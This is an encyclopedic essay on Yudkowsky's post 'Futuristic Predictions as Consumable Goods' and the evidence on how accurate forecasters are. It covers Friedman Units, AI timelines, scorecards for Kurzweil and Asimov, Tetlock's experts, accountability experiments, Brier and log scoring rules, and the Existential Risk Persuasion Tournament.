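# Yudkowsky's "Futuristic Predictions as Consumable Goods" and unaccountable forecasting

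## What the 2007 post argues

"Futuristic Predictions as Consumable Goods" is a short blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. It appeared on 10 April 2007 on Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson had started a few months earlier as a group blog about errors of judgment. The post tries to explain why futurists, who make public predictions about technology or society years ahead, keep making the same mistakes. Yudkowsky argues that people make and enjoy predictions in the present and then forget them, so futurists have no reason to become more accurate. Such predictions are unaccountable forecasts, meaning that their makers neither gain nor lose anything when the outcome is known, usually because nobody recorded the predictions or went back to check them.

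Yudkowsky was writing about his own circle. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The New York Times article *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) introduced him as the institute's founder, who had spent two decades telling people that building powerful AI is a terrible idea. He makes predictions too, so whatever the post establishes about futurists also applies to him.

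### Friedman Units and "3-5 years"

The post starts from a joke about the Iraq War. Thomas Friedman, the foreign affairs columnist of the New York Times, kept saying that the next six months would be decisive, and in 2006 the blogger Duncan Black proposed the Friedman Unit, equal to six months. In the post's opening lines, quoted on LessWrong's wiki page *Friedman unit*, Yudkowsky cites Wikipedia for the claims that people called the next six months the critical period in Iraq on more than 30 occasions between 2003 and 2007, and that Friedman did so eight times in four years.

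Eight looks low. FAIR's *Tom Friedman's Flexible Deadlines*, the media watchdog's list that prompted the joke, contains twelve dated quotations from November 2003 to April 2006, plus a thirteenth from May 2006 in its introduction. The commentator Daniel Pipes (2006), in *Humor Thomas Friedman's Iraq Predictions*, credits FAIR with fourteen. His version adds an item from June 2004, in which Friedman told a radio interviewer that it might be over in a week, a month or six months, which doesn't set a clear deadline. Counting only FAIR's quotations that mention six months, and treating three from a single week of December 2005 as one, gives eight, but it is unclear whether Wikipedia's editors counted this way. The argument works equally well with any of these numbers.

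More importantly, Friedman mostly predicted that the next few months would show whether success was possible, not that it would happen. In October 2004 he wrote that they would show "whether we have liberated a country or uncorked a civil war." By September 2005 he was again giving it six months to become "very clear", so by his own account the earlier period had ended without an answer. This kind of failed prediction is easy to overlook because it doesn't make headlines when matters fail to become clear. Others made similar predictions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Next six months critical to US's effort in Iraq... again?* reported in March 2007 that most top military officers thought the next six months were critical, and noted that US officials had set deadlines of about that length before.

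Yudkowsky's second case concerns some of his colleagues in AI, whom he does not name. He wrote that they had been promising "spectacular success" in "3-5 years" for as long as he had known them, which was since 2000 or earlier.

A prediction gives its audience an immediate feeling of "delicious goodness or delicious horror", in the words of a wiki summary that *[SEQ RERUN] Futuristic Predictions as Consumable Goods* reprints. The forecaster is also rewarded immediately, mostly with attention. Then both forget the prediction. Yudkowsky asked his readers whether they could remember what they had for breakfast on 9 April 2006, a year and a day before the post, a line that one reader quoted in the LessWrong rerun. The argument doesn't require forecasters to be dishonest, since they forget too. But accuracy only becomes clear later, so it cannot affect which predictions sell now. If "six months"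 sells for wars and "3-5 years" sells for AI projects, forecasters have no reason to change their estimates.

Yudkowsky made the point more bluntly in *Disappointment in the Future* (December 2008). He wrote that a television station that interviews a pundit doesn't bother to show what the pundit predicted three years before, because "Futurism Isn't About Prediction."

If all this is right, we should see several patterns beyond the two anecdotes. Forecast dates for the same event would keep getting later, so the event would stay about as far away as ever. Few people would go back to old predictions, and audiences would not favor forecasters who turned out right. Predictions would improve once somebody kept score. The post asserts or implies all of these without separating them, but some could be true and others false, since a forecast that nobody checks may still be accurate and a forecaster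 who is checked every year may learn nothing.

The claim about keeping score has the least support. Hanson (2006) had made a related point in a letter to the *Wilson Quarterly* about an issue on the future. The contributors who specialised in future studies had carefully avoided making predictions, while the others, who could expect no review of their accuracy, made dramatic ones. Hanson argued that people who expect to be assessed have an incentive to be careful. That supports Yudkowsky on incentives, but the specialists' caution produced no predictions, which doesn't help anyone who wanted a forecast. Some professionals avoid prediction on principle. The blog post *prediction will eat itself* (2006), written by a futurist, calls the field "futures", in the plural, and describes prediction on its own as a limited and sometimes dangerous stance.

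### When a receding date is damning

Both of Yudkowsky's examples rely on the inference that a forecaster whose date keeps moving is not serious. The American Prospect made this inference about Friedman, saying that a window of opportunity cannot move forward constantly and indefinitely. That is true of a literal window, but whether it is true of a forecast depends on how confident the forecaster was.

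Suppose an AI researcher says every year, starting in 2000, that his project has an even chance of succeeding within four years (the middle of "3-5"). If the chance of success in any one year is a constant *p*, four failures in a row have probability (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.5, which makes *p* about 16%. The chance of getting from 2000 to 2007 without success is then (1 − *p*)⁷, or about 30%, even if the researcher is honest and perfectly accurate in repeating the same forecast every year. If he had instead correctly put the chance of success within four years at 90%, seven years of failure would have a probability under 2%.

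The same calculation applies to Friedman if any outcome that settled the question he had posed counts as a success. His window was much shorter, at six months, and FAIR's quotations span about two and a half years, or five windows.

| Stated chance within the window | Four-year window: seven years with no success | Six-month window: two and a half years with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 24% |
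| 50% | 30% | 3% |
| 75% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 0.001% |

Friedman's record looks far worse than the AI researchers'. His run of misses would have had even a 30% chance of happening only if he had meant that the next six months had about a one in five chance of being decisive. Nobody hearing "the next six months really are going to determine" would have understood him that way.

This calculation is a little too generous to the researchers, however, because it assumes that they knew the yearly chance of success and that seven years of failure taught them nothing about it. Suppose instead that the researcher said "even odds" in 2000 because he could not tell whether his problem was easy (a 90% chance of success within four years) or hard (10%), and gave each possibility equal weight. Seven years without success would not be very surprising, since the probability was about 42%. But that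 outcome is nearly fifty times likelier if the problem is hard, so by 2007 he should be almost sure that it is, and should put his chance of success in the next four years at about 12%. If he still offers even odds, his original forecast was fine, but he has failed to update it.

This arithmetic requires the forecaster to state a probability, and "3-5 years" doesn't include one. The forecast also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for judging whether it came true, and "spectacular success" is too vague for that. Soon after Yudkowsky's post, another contributor to Overcoming Bias took up his complaint in *Predicting the Future with Futures* and copied out forecasts from betting markets that had both. Traders put the chance of an American or Israeli air strike on Iran at about 10% by the end of June 2007, 15% by the end of September and 25% by the end of the year. Even these contracts needed careful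 reading. The contributor had to read the one on bird flu reaching the United States closely to find out that it meant bird flu in birds. Traders also gave a US recession before the end of 2007 a 17% chance. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, later put the start of one in December 2007, so whether that forecast came true depends on the contract's exact wording.

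A single resolved forecast is weak evidence about the forecaster, because an event with a 17% chance should sometimes happen. Forecasters can instead be judged on calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 70% of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Judging this requires a record of all the forecaster's resolved predictions, including the misses, and preferably on unrelated subjects. By 2007, the deadlines in our researcher's statements of 2000, 2001, 2002 and 2003 had all passed, and all four statements were false. This looks like zero correct out of four predictions made at 50%, but the four windows overlap and concern the same project, so the misses are closer to one failure than to four independent ones.

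The contributor who copied out the market prices had played the Foresight Exchange, a forecasting game with play money, almost since it opened in 1994. His score had stayed close to 1.0 throughout, no better than he would have done by flipping a coin. He wrote that the game had given him a more sobering view of his abilities, but thirteen years of scores had apparently not improved his results. This is only one man's record, and a flat score in a market may only mean that the other players were improving too, but it is not what one would expect if keeping score reliably made people better forecasters.

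### Other reasons why nobody checks

Yudkowsky's account relies mostly on people forgetting predictions, but his main example fits it badly. People did remember what Friedman had said. FAIR compiled the list, bloggers turned it into a unit of measurement, and in September 2007 Friedman conceded on Stephen Colbert's television show that the units had run out. He still remained a celebrated columnist. Rich Lowry, a conservative editor quoted in The American Prospect, looked at the whole series and noted ruefully that he would have agreed every time.

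Hanson's explanation, that audiences have little interest in accuracy to begin with, suits this case better. In *On Futurism*, he observes that almost everyone known for thoughts about the future became known for something else first, and he concludes that people use opinions about the future to affiliate with those who already have high status. He also disputes the common suspicion that futurists make twenty-year forecasts because their careers will be over by the time anyone can check them. He points out that a person could make such forecasts at 20, 40 and 60 and have them checked at 40, 60 and 80. Society could then listen to the eighty-year-olds with good records, but he would bet that it would mostly ignore them unless they had some other claim to status. Nobody has tested that guess, but it shows where he and Yudkowsky disagree. Keeping records of forecasts could fix the problem if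 people merely forget them, but not if people never cared whether they were accurate.

Sociologists of technology have a less gloomy explanation, which is that people use predictions about a new technology to raise money and recruit allies to build it, and that this can work even if the predicted date is wrong. Harro van Lente helped to found this field, the sociology of expectations, and Mads Borup and others surveyed it in 2006. The suspicion that predictions are used to raise money is an old one in AI. *Conclusion: The Limits of Hype*, a student project at Swarthmore College, repeats the charge that a "wall of pro-AI propaganda" keeps money flowing to researchers, but it gives no measurements. The colleagues' "3-5 years" does seem about as long as a funder would wait. But Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that predictions most commonly put AI 15 to 25 years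 away, which is too far off for most grant applications, and that non-experts with nothing to fund favoured the same range.

Honest error also explains some of the short timelines. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, quotes a history of the field in which the first AI researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate those principles in chess and then apply them elsewhere. People who believe that will give short timelines even in private.

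Yudkowsky had himself attributed bad predictions to honest error the year before. In May 2006 a mailing-list correspondent asked him whether somebody should warn people about irresponsible predictions. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, answered that popular futurism was "screwed up far beyond the point where I could repair it", and that building an AI would be easier than getting people to stop predicting when AI would arrive. He blamed the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely the same suspension was together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though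 both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

Another experiment in the same message is directly relevant to the 2007 post because its subjects had money at stake. Students chose a sequence of colours to bet on in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red, and would win $25 if their sequence came up. Of 125 students, 65% picked green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can never appear without it. When the experimenters explained this, 76% of subjects agreed and switched. So a lack of incentives cannot be the only thing wrong with predictions, though a single bet doesn't show what years of feedback would do.

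These explanations imply different results if, for example, a newspaper printed each pundit's track record beside the column. If the problem is that readers forget, they should drift towards the accurate pundits, and the others should improve or lose their audience. Hanson would expect readers not to care. The sociologists' explanation could be tested by comparing what the same researcher says in a grant proposal and in an anonymous survey, since predictions made to raise money should be bolder in the proposal. Honest error would produce no such gap, and it should shrink with feedback. A reader of *Disappointment in the Future* suggested that publishers pick the most exciting forecasts from a wide range, so the ones people hear about are likely to be wrong. If so, unpublished forecasts should turn out better than the famous ones. Several of these explanations could easily be true together,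 and how much each matters may well differ between a war columnist and an AI laboratory.

Some forecasters now revise their predictions openly, which the post gives no reason to expect. In 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, shortened their estimates of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. They published the old figures beside the new ones, gave their reasons, and wrote that progress had been faster than they expected.

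## Old predictions checked after the fact

The most direct way to find out whether futurists are accurate is to grade their old predictions. The grader collects them, decides what each one meant and when it was due, and marks it true or false. Several people have done this, for AI and for futurism in general, and their results range from hopeless to fairly good, sometimes for the same futurist. Much of that variation comes from the grading, so it helps to know the method's weaknesses before looking at any scores.

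People can only grade predictions that somebody wrote down and kept. Famous predictions are more likely to survive than dull ones, and concrete predictions are the easiest to grade. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, which in 2026 graded a well-known essay on AI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, acknowledges that this makes any scorecard favour claims with numbers over strategic claims that may matter more.

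Checking an old prediction also requires deciding what its words meant. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that ten people spend a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged the proposal very wrong, because the tasks were all much harder than the organisers had thought and nobody had completed them almost sixty years later. That seems fair to the spirit of the proposal, but the quoted sentence literally requires only a significant advance on one problem, so a generous grader could count it as correct.

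Even when everyone accepts a forecaster's grade, interpreting it requires knowing how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extravagant opinions. A futurist who got 40% right on things that nobody else expected could be far more useful. But there is no standard measure of how hard a prediction was at the time, and hindsight makes difficulty hard to judge because things that happened tend to look obvious.

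### Sixty years of AI timelines

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 analysis used data from Yudkowsky's own institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature available online and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Over a third of the dated predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years away. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and did not converge over the six decades. Predictions whose dates had passed looked much like those still open.

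Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, and the 2014 paper repeated this. If true, it would have suggested that AI researchers know nothing special about when AI will arrive. Grace (2016) traced the mistake to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. She explained it in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts.

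The correction doesn't affect the clustering or the wide disagreement, since neither depends on who counts as an expert. The claim about experts no longer stands, though the correction alone gives no reason to think that experts do better. The correction also weakens the case against fundraising as a motive, which rested partly on non-experts favouring the same range.

Yudkowsky's argument implies that forecasters should keep predicting AI about the same number of years away, and until 2012 they roughly did. This supports his argument less than it seems to, because the figures pool many people and so don't show any one person pushing back a date. An honest forecaster could also have kept the same horizon. If AI had always had a 50% chance of arriving within the next 20 years, there would still have been about a 12% chance of none between 1950 and 2012. Finally, the data contain only dates,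 not what the forecasters or their audiences got out of the predictions.

In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. That would be a nearly pure case of prediction for present enjoyment, but Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea and found no evidence for it.

AI forecasts have since stopped placing the predicted date a constant number of years away. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* reports that the median expert date moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years, which cut the gap from about forty years to about seven. Current AI timelines may have other problems, but the date is no longer receding. The size of the shift is approximate because the definitions vary.

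### Four scores for Ray Kurzweil

The 2014 paper also graded the predictions for 2009 in inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The researchers split these into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. Each volunteer graded at least ten statements, and one graded all of them, for a total of 531 grades, or about three per statement. The volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011, and their instructions stressed that a prediction had to be useful to someone planning ahead in 1999.

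Kurzweil had already scored himself on 108 predictions from the same book. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 "entirely correct" and put another 13 in the next category down. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, taken from Wikipedia. One of Kurzweil's business partners had cited that list as evidence that Kurzweil was right 86% of the time. Luu found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate had come true.

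| Grader | What they graded | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 172 statements for 2009 | Marked true or weakly true | 42% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The same marks | Marked true | 27% |
| Luu | 59 predictions, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | True as written, in every part | 7% |

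Some of the difference comes from the lists, but a lot comes from how graders decide what counts as a single prediction. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong, since only the book-sized ones had arrived. A grader who split it into four would have recorded one hit and three misses. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the LessWrong post that published the volunteers' results, pointed out that graders also have to decide whether "X is Y" means always, usually, sometimes or at least once. The commenter added that when graders misunderstand a prediction, this also lowers the forecaster's score, because most random statements about the future are false.

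Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% impressive, given how specific many of the statements were, but the 94% bothered them. They concluded that Kurzweil makes poor use of feedback, and that his model of exponential progress in computing deserves more attention than his personal judgment. This failure differs from the forgetting that Yudkowsky described, because Kurzweil went back to his old predictions and came away believing that he had been right about nearly all of them. The same paper mentions that people unconsciously edit their memories so that they remember having been right, a psychological finding that would explain his belief.

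In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise, with 34 volunteers marking Kurzweil's 105 predictions for 2019. These did considerably worse, with about 12% of the individual marks being "true". Luu correctly objected that this is not the share of predictions that came true. Averaging the marks for each prediction leaves only 3 of the 105 closest to "true". He also called the 12% figure nonsensical, which seems too harsh, since 24 of the volunteers marked every prediction.

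### Novelists and professional futurists

Luu's low score for Kurzweil was part of a broader disagreement about how well people can predict the distant future. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that nobody should take such arguments seriously because people are bad at predicting the distant future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) tried to check whether that was true.

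Karnofsky asked a research group, Arb Research, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction rather than for being right about the future, and Arb graded only their nonfiction. Arb worked through 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Of the predictions reaching at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Clarke's rate was close to Asimov's, but Karnofsky found Clarke's correct predictions less impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and photographs as well as to see the caller. He also predicted that visitors to the 2014 World's Fair would watch ballet inside a slowly revolving television cube, but no World's Fair was held that year.

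Karnofsky called the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless. One reader doubted that the sample was as neutral as Karnofsky thought, because science fiction writers whose imagined futures came to look ridiculous might never have joined the "Big Three".

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged all of them poor forecasters. Among those he could score, the business writer Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% of his predictions correct. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

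Part of the gap comes from how the predictions were scored. Arb sorted them into right, wrong, and a middle group of ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky left the middle group out of his percentages, whereas Luu counts a near miss as a miss. Luu also refuses to score a statement that something "may" happen, since nothing could make it false. Arb had scored one such statement as right, a passage saying that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest".

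Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and a US Air Force airborne command post. A reader of Karnofsky's post objected that Heinlein had meant active control by a central computer. Arb's data collector agreed and changed the grade to ambiguous, but the reader thought the prediction was a complete miss. A miss would have lowered Heinlein's score, whereas Karnofsky's percentages leave out ambiguous predictions.

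Luu accepts, however, that the three novelists still score well above his futurists even if near misses count as misses, so marking doesn't explain the whole difference. Yudkowsky would probably have expected this, since the futurists were selling predictions and the novelists were mainly selling stories. The comparison is only suggestive because both groups are so small.

The difficulty of the predictions is harder to measure. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly dull, such as that the world economy would not collapse. Arb rated each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on), and Karnofsky thought that Asimov's correct predictions held up well on this scale. But Arb already knew the outcomes when it assigned the ratings. A reader suggested looking at what sceptics had said at the time, which would be a better baseline but take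 much more work.

Karnofsky only needed to show that long-range prediction is not hopeless, and the novelists' record supports that. But that record is no reason to believe a professional futurist's confident statements, which are usually false as written, judging by Luu's evidence.

### Grading AI predictions today

People now often grade AI predictions after only a year or so. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends each issue with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following issue. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those partly right. The report's writers grade their own predictions, as the AI Futures Project did in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

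AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public scorecard of other people's predictions, with two AI models checking the verdicts. On 15 August 2026 it listed 12 predictions, of which five had settled and one was a hit. By 4 September it listed 11, still with one hit from five settled. A prediction about AI agents earning revenue, pending in August, was no longer listed. The hit, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, appears under Yudkowsky's name.

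The 20% score may understate how accurate AI predictions are in general, because the site is meant to log "the loudest public predictions about AI", and loud predictions are likely to be extreme. Even if the five were a random sample, one correct prediction would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

The verdict on a forecast also depends on the grading rules. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That verdict may well be correct, but the headcount doesn't show it, because Hinton's forecast was about the software's performance, and hospitals could have kept hiring radiologists even if he had been right about that.

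The most disputed entry is a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The wording comes from the newsletter thinkaiprompt. The six-month deadline for the first prediction was 10 September 2025. He did not say whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it.

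If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was wrong. About a year after the prediction, the same newsletter cited GitHub data that put AI-assisted code at around 46% of files where programmers had the tool switched on. The AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed, and *2025 in AI predictions* calls it "False in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. That condition is sensible, since an AI can produce many lines of little value, but it isn't in his sentence, and counting lines is at least as literal a reading of his words.

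About seven months after making the prediction, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies Anthropic worked with, though he qualified this when Benioff pressed him. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably accepts this narrower reading but still doubts that the figure had reached 90%. Other critics reject the narrower reading because Amodei did not limit the claim to Anthropic when he made it in March.

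Later figures suggest that the narrow version of Amodei's forecast came true, but late. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic merged around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September, and that its own AI, Claude, was the heaviest user of the system that stores them. These figures don't measure the share of code written by AI, but human programmers could hardly have produced a twelvefold rise in four months, so AI was very probably writing nearly all of Anthropic's code by September, a year after the deadline. The forecast was for three to six months, so "missed" is the right grade. Still, somebody choosing a career in March 2025 would have done better to believe Amodei than to assume that programming would stay much the same.

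## Forecasts recorded in advance and scored

Most of the argument over Hinton's and Amodei's predictions was about what their words meant. Forecasters can avoid this by giving a probability for a question that somebody will resolve (settle as true or false) by a rule fixed in advance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting such forecasts from political experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

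### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock got 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes. An expert might have to divide ten points among GDP growth below 1.75%, from 1.75% to 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which measures how close the expert came to giving 100% to things that happened and 0% to things that didn't. An expert who avoids committing to any outcome can score very well on calibration but badly on discrimination.

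The experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome one chance in three. Simple formulas that extrapolated from the recent past did better, and more sophisticated statistical models did much better. Neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field helped. The experts did easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which people who cite the book rarely mention. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the comparison with chance is unfair, because the questions were hard and the three options ruled out silly answers such as growth of a million per cent. That is a reasonable objection to the one-in-three rule, but it doesn't excuse the experts for doing worse than the simple formulas.

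Good forecasters differed from bad ones in how they thought. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere, from foxes, who combine many small and conflicting ideas. Hedgehogs tended to agree that it is annoying to listen to someone who cannot make up his mind. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs.

According to the economist John Kay's summary, Tetlock also found that people consult bad forecasters more often than good ones, and that more famous experts make worse forecasts. This goes further than Yudkowsky's argument, which only requires that accuracy not affect demand. If more famous experts forecast worse, whatever makes them popular must also make their forecasts worse, or at least be more common among people who forecast badly. Confidence is the obvious candidate. Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political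 Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that an expert who wants a lot of media attention should not be diffident.

It is less clear why the famous experts did worse. Collins points out that the experts were filling in a survey with no serious stakes and no public shaming, so the famous ones had no audience to please when they made these forecasts. Broadcasters may pick people who already think like hedgehogs, or years of supplying bold opinions may become a habit. The rewards Yudkowsky described would have changed people's forecasts only in the second case.

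### What happens when forecasters are accountable

Tetlock's experts didn't learn much from being wrong. When an outcome surprised them, he calculated how much they should have changed their minds, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes changed their minds about 59% as much as they should have and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Many experts remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Others said their prediction had nearly come true, but almost nobody made that excuse for a rival.

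These experts had little reason to care about their scores, however. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) came closest to testing whether keeping score improves predictions. They used a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, with up to 137 questions between August 2014 and June 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to three kinds of accountability. Some were accountable only for their accuracy. Others were accountable for their process, meaning the quality of their written reasoning and signs of diligence such as how often they updated their forecasts. A hybrid group was accountable equally for both.

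In a separate comparison, one group was not held accountable for its forecasts. The researchers measured error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The unaccountable group's averaged forecasts scored 0.41, compared with 0.28 for people held accountable for accuracy.

The difference is large, but the comparison is weak. The unaccountable group had no training in forecasting, although this probably mattered little, since trained and untrained people who were accountable for accuracy scored about the same. The group also got no feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expecting a score from the effect of seeing one. Finally, one passage in the paper says people were randomly assigned to this group, but the results section says they were not.

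The comparison between the three randomly assigned groups is more trustworthy. Averaged forecasts scored 0.28 under accountability for accuracy, 0.30 under the hybrid and 0.33 under accountability for process. Individuals in the accuracy and process groups did equally well on early questions, but those in the accuracy group did better on later ones, as one would expect if people were learning from their scores. These differences were small, and over the whole season they were significant on only one of two measures of error.

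Chang and colleagues also showed the forecasters' comments to other participants. Comments from the process group changed a reader's forecast 10.6% of the time, against 8.2% for the accuracy group. So people who had to answer for their explanations were more persuasive but less accurate than those who had to answer for results. A newspaper columnist is much closer to the process group. Friedman, for example, answered to his readers every week, but not for his forecasts. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Tetlock, notes that accountability sometimes just makes people conform to their audience's views.

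The experiment therefore gives some support to the claim that keeping score improves predictions, but futurists rarely work under similar conditions. Participants received about three accuracy scores a month, while someone predicting what the world will be like in 2045 may never receive one. Chang and colleagues thought their results were most relevant to forecasts 12 to 24 months ahead.

### Two ways to score the same forecast

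A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number measuring accuracy, and the choice of rule can change how bad a mistake looks. For example, forecasters in a 2022 tournament predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments, had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

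If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the Brier score is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. (Chang and colleagues used a version that adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) The logarithmic penalty is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower is better under both rules, and both reward honesty. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but says *p* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster says *q*.

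| Stated chance | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not | Log penalty if it happens | Log penalty if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% (domain experts) | 0.84 | 0.007 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two groups look almost equally wrong on the Brier score but far apart on the logarithmic penalty. The Brier score depends on the distance between the forecast and certainty, which was 98 percentage points for the superforecasters and 91 for the experts, and it cannot exceed 1. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and the gap between two forecasters depends on the ratio of their probabilities. The experts thought gold was 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so the two penalties differ by ln 3.7, or 1.3. If the superforecasters had said 0.23%, their Brier score would have risen only from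 0.95 to 0.995, but their logarithmic penalty would have risen from 3.8 to 6.1.

One chance in 43 and one in 12 are very different for somebody deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely event, and the logarithmic penalty reflects this. Its drawback is that anyone who says 0% and turns out wrong gets an infinite penalty, which no number of later successes can offset. Under both rules, the experts' answer would score better over many similar questions if such events happened more than about one time in twenty. A single Olympiad is very little evidence of how often they happen.

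### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad question was one of 172 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it to collect forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and to see whether participants who disagreed could persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

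Both groups underestimated AI progress. Besides the Olympiad question, three questions were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Across all four questions, the experts gave the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

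Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. This may be because both groups expected clean technology to advance faster than it did, but the experts overestimated its progress by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. On these questions, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and clean technology, which made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about hydrogen.

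Both groups comfortably beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same twenty years earlier. The algorithms were hard to beat partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they didn't beat the trend algorithm.

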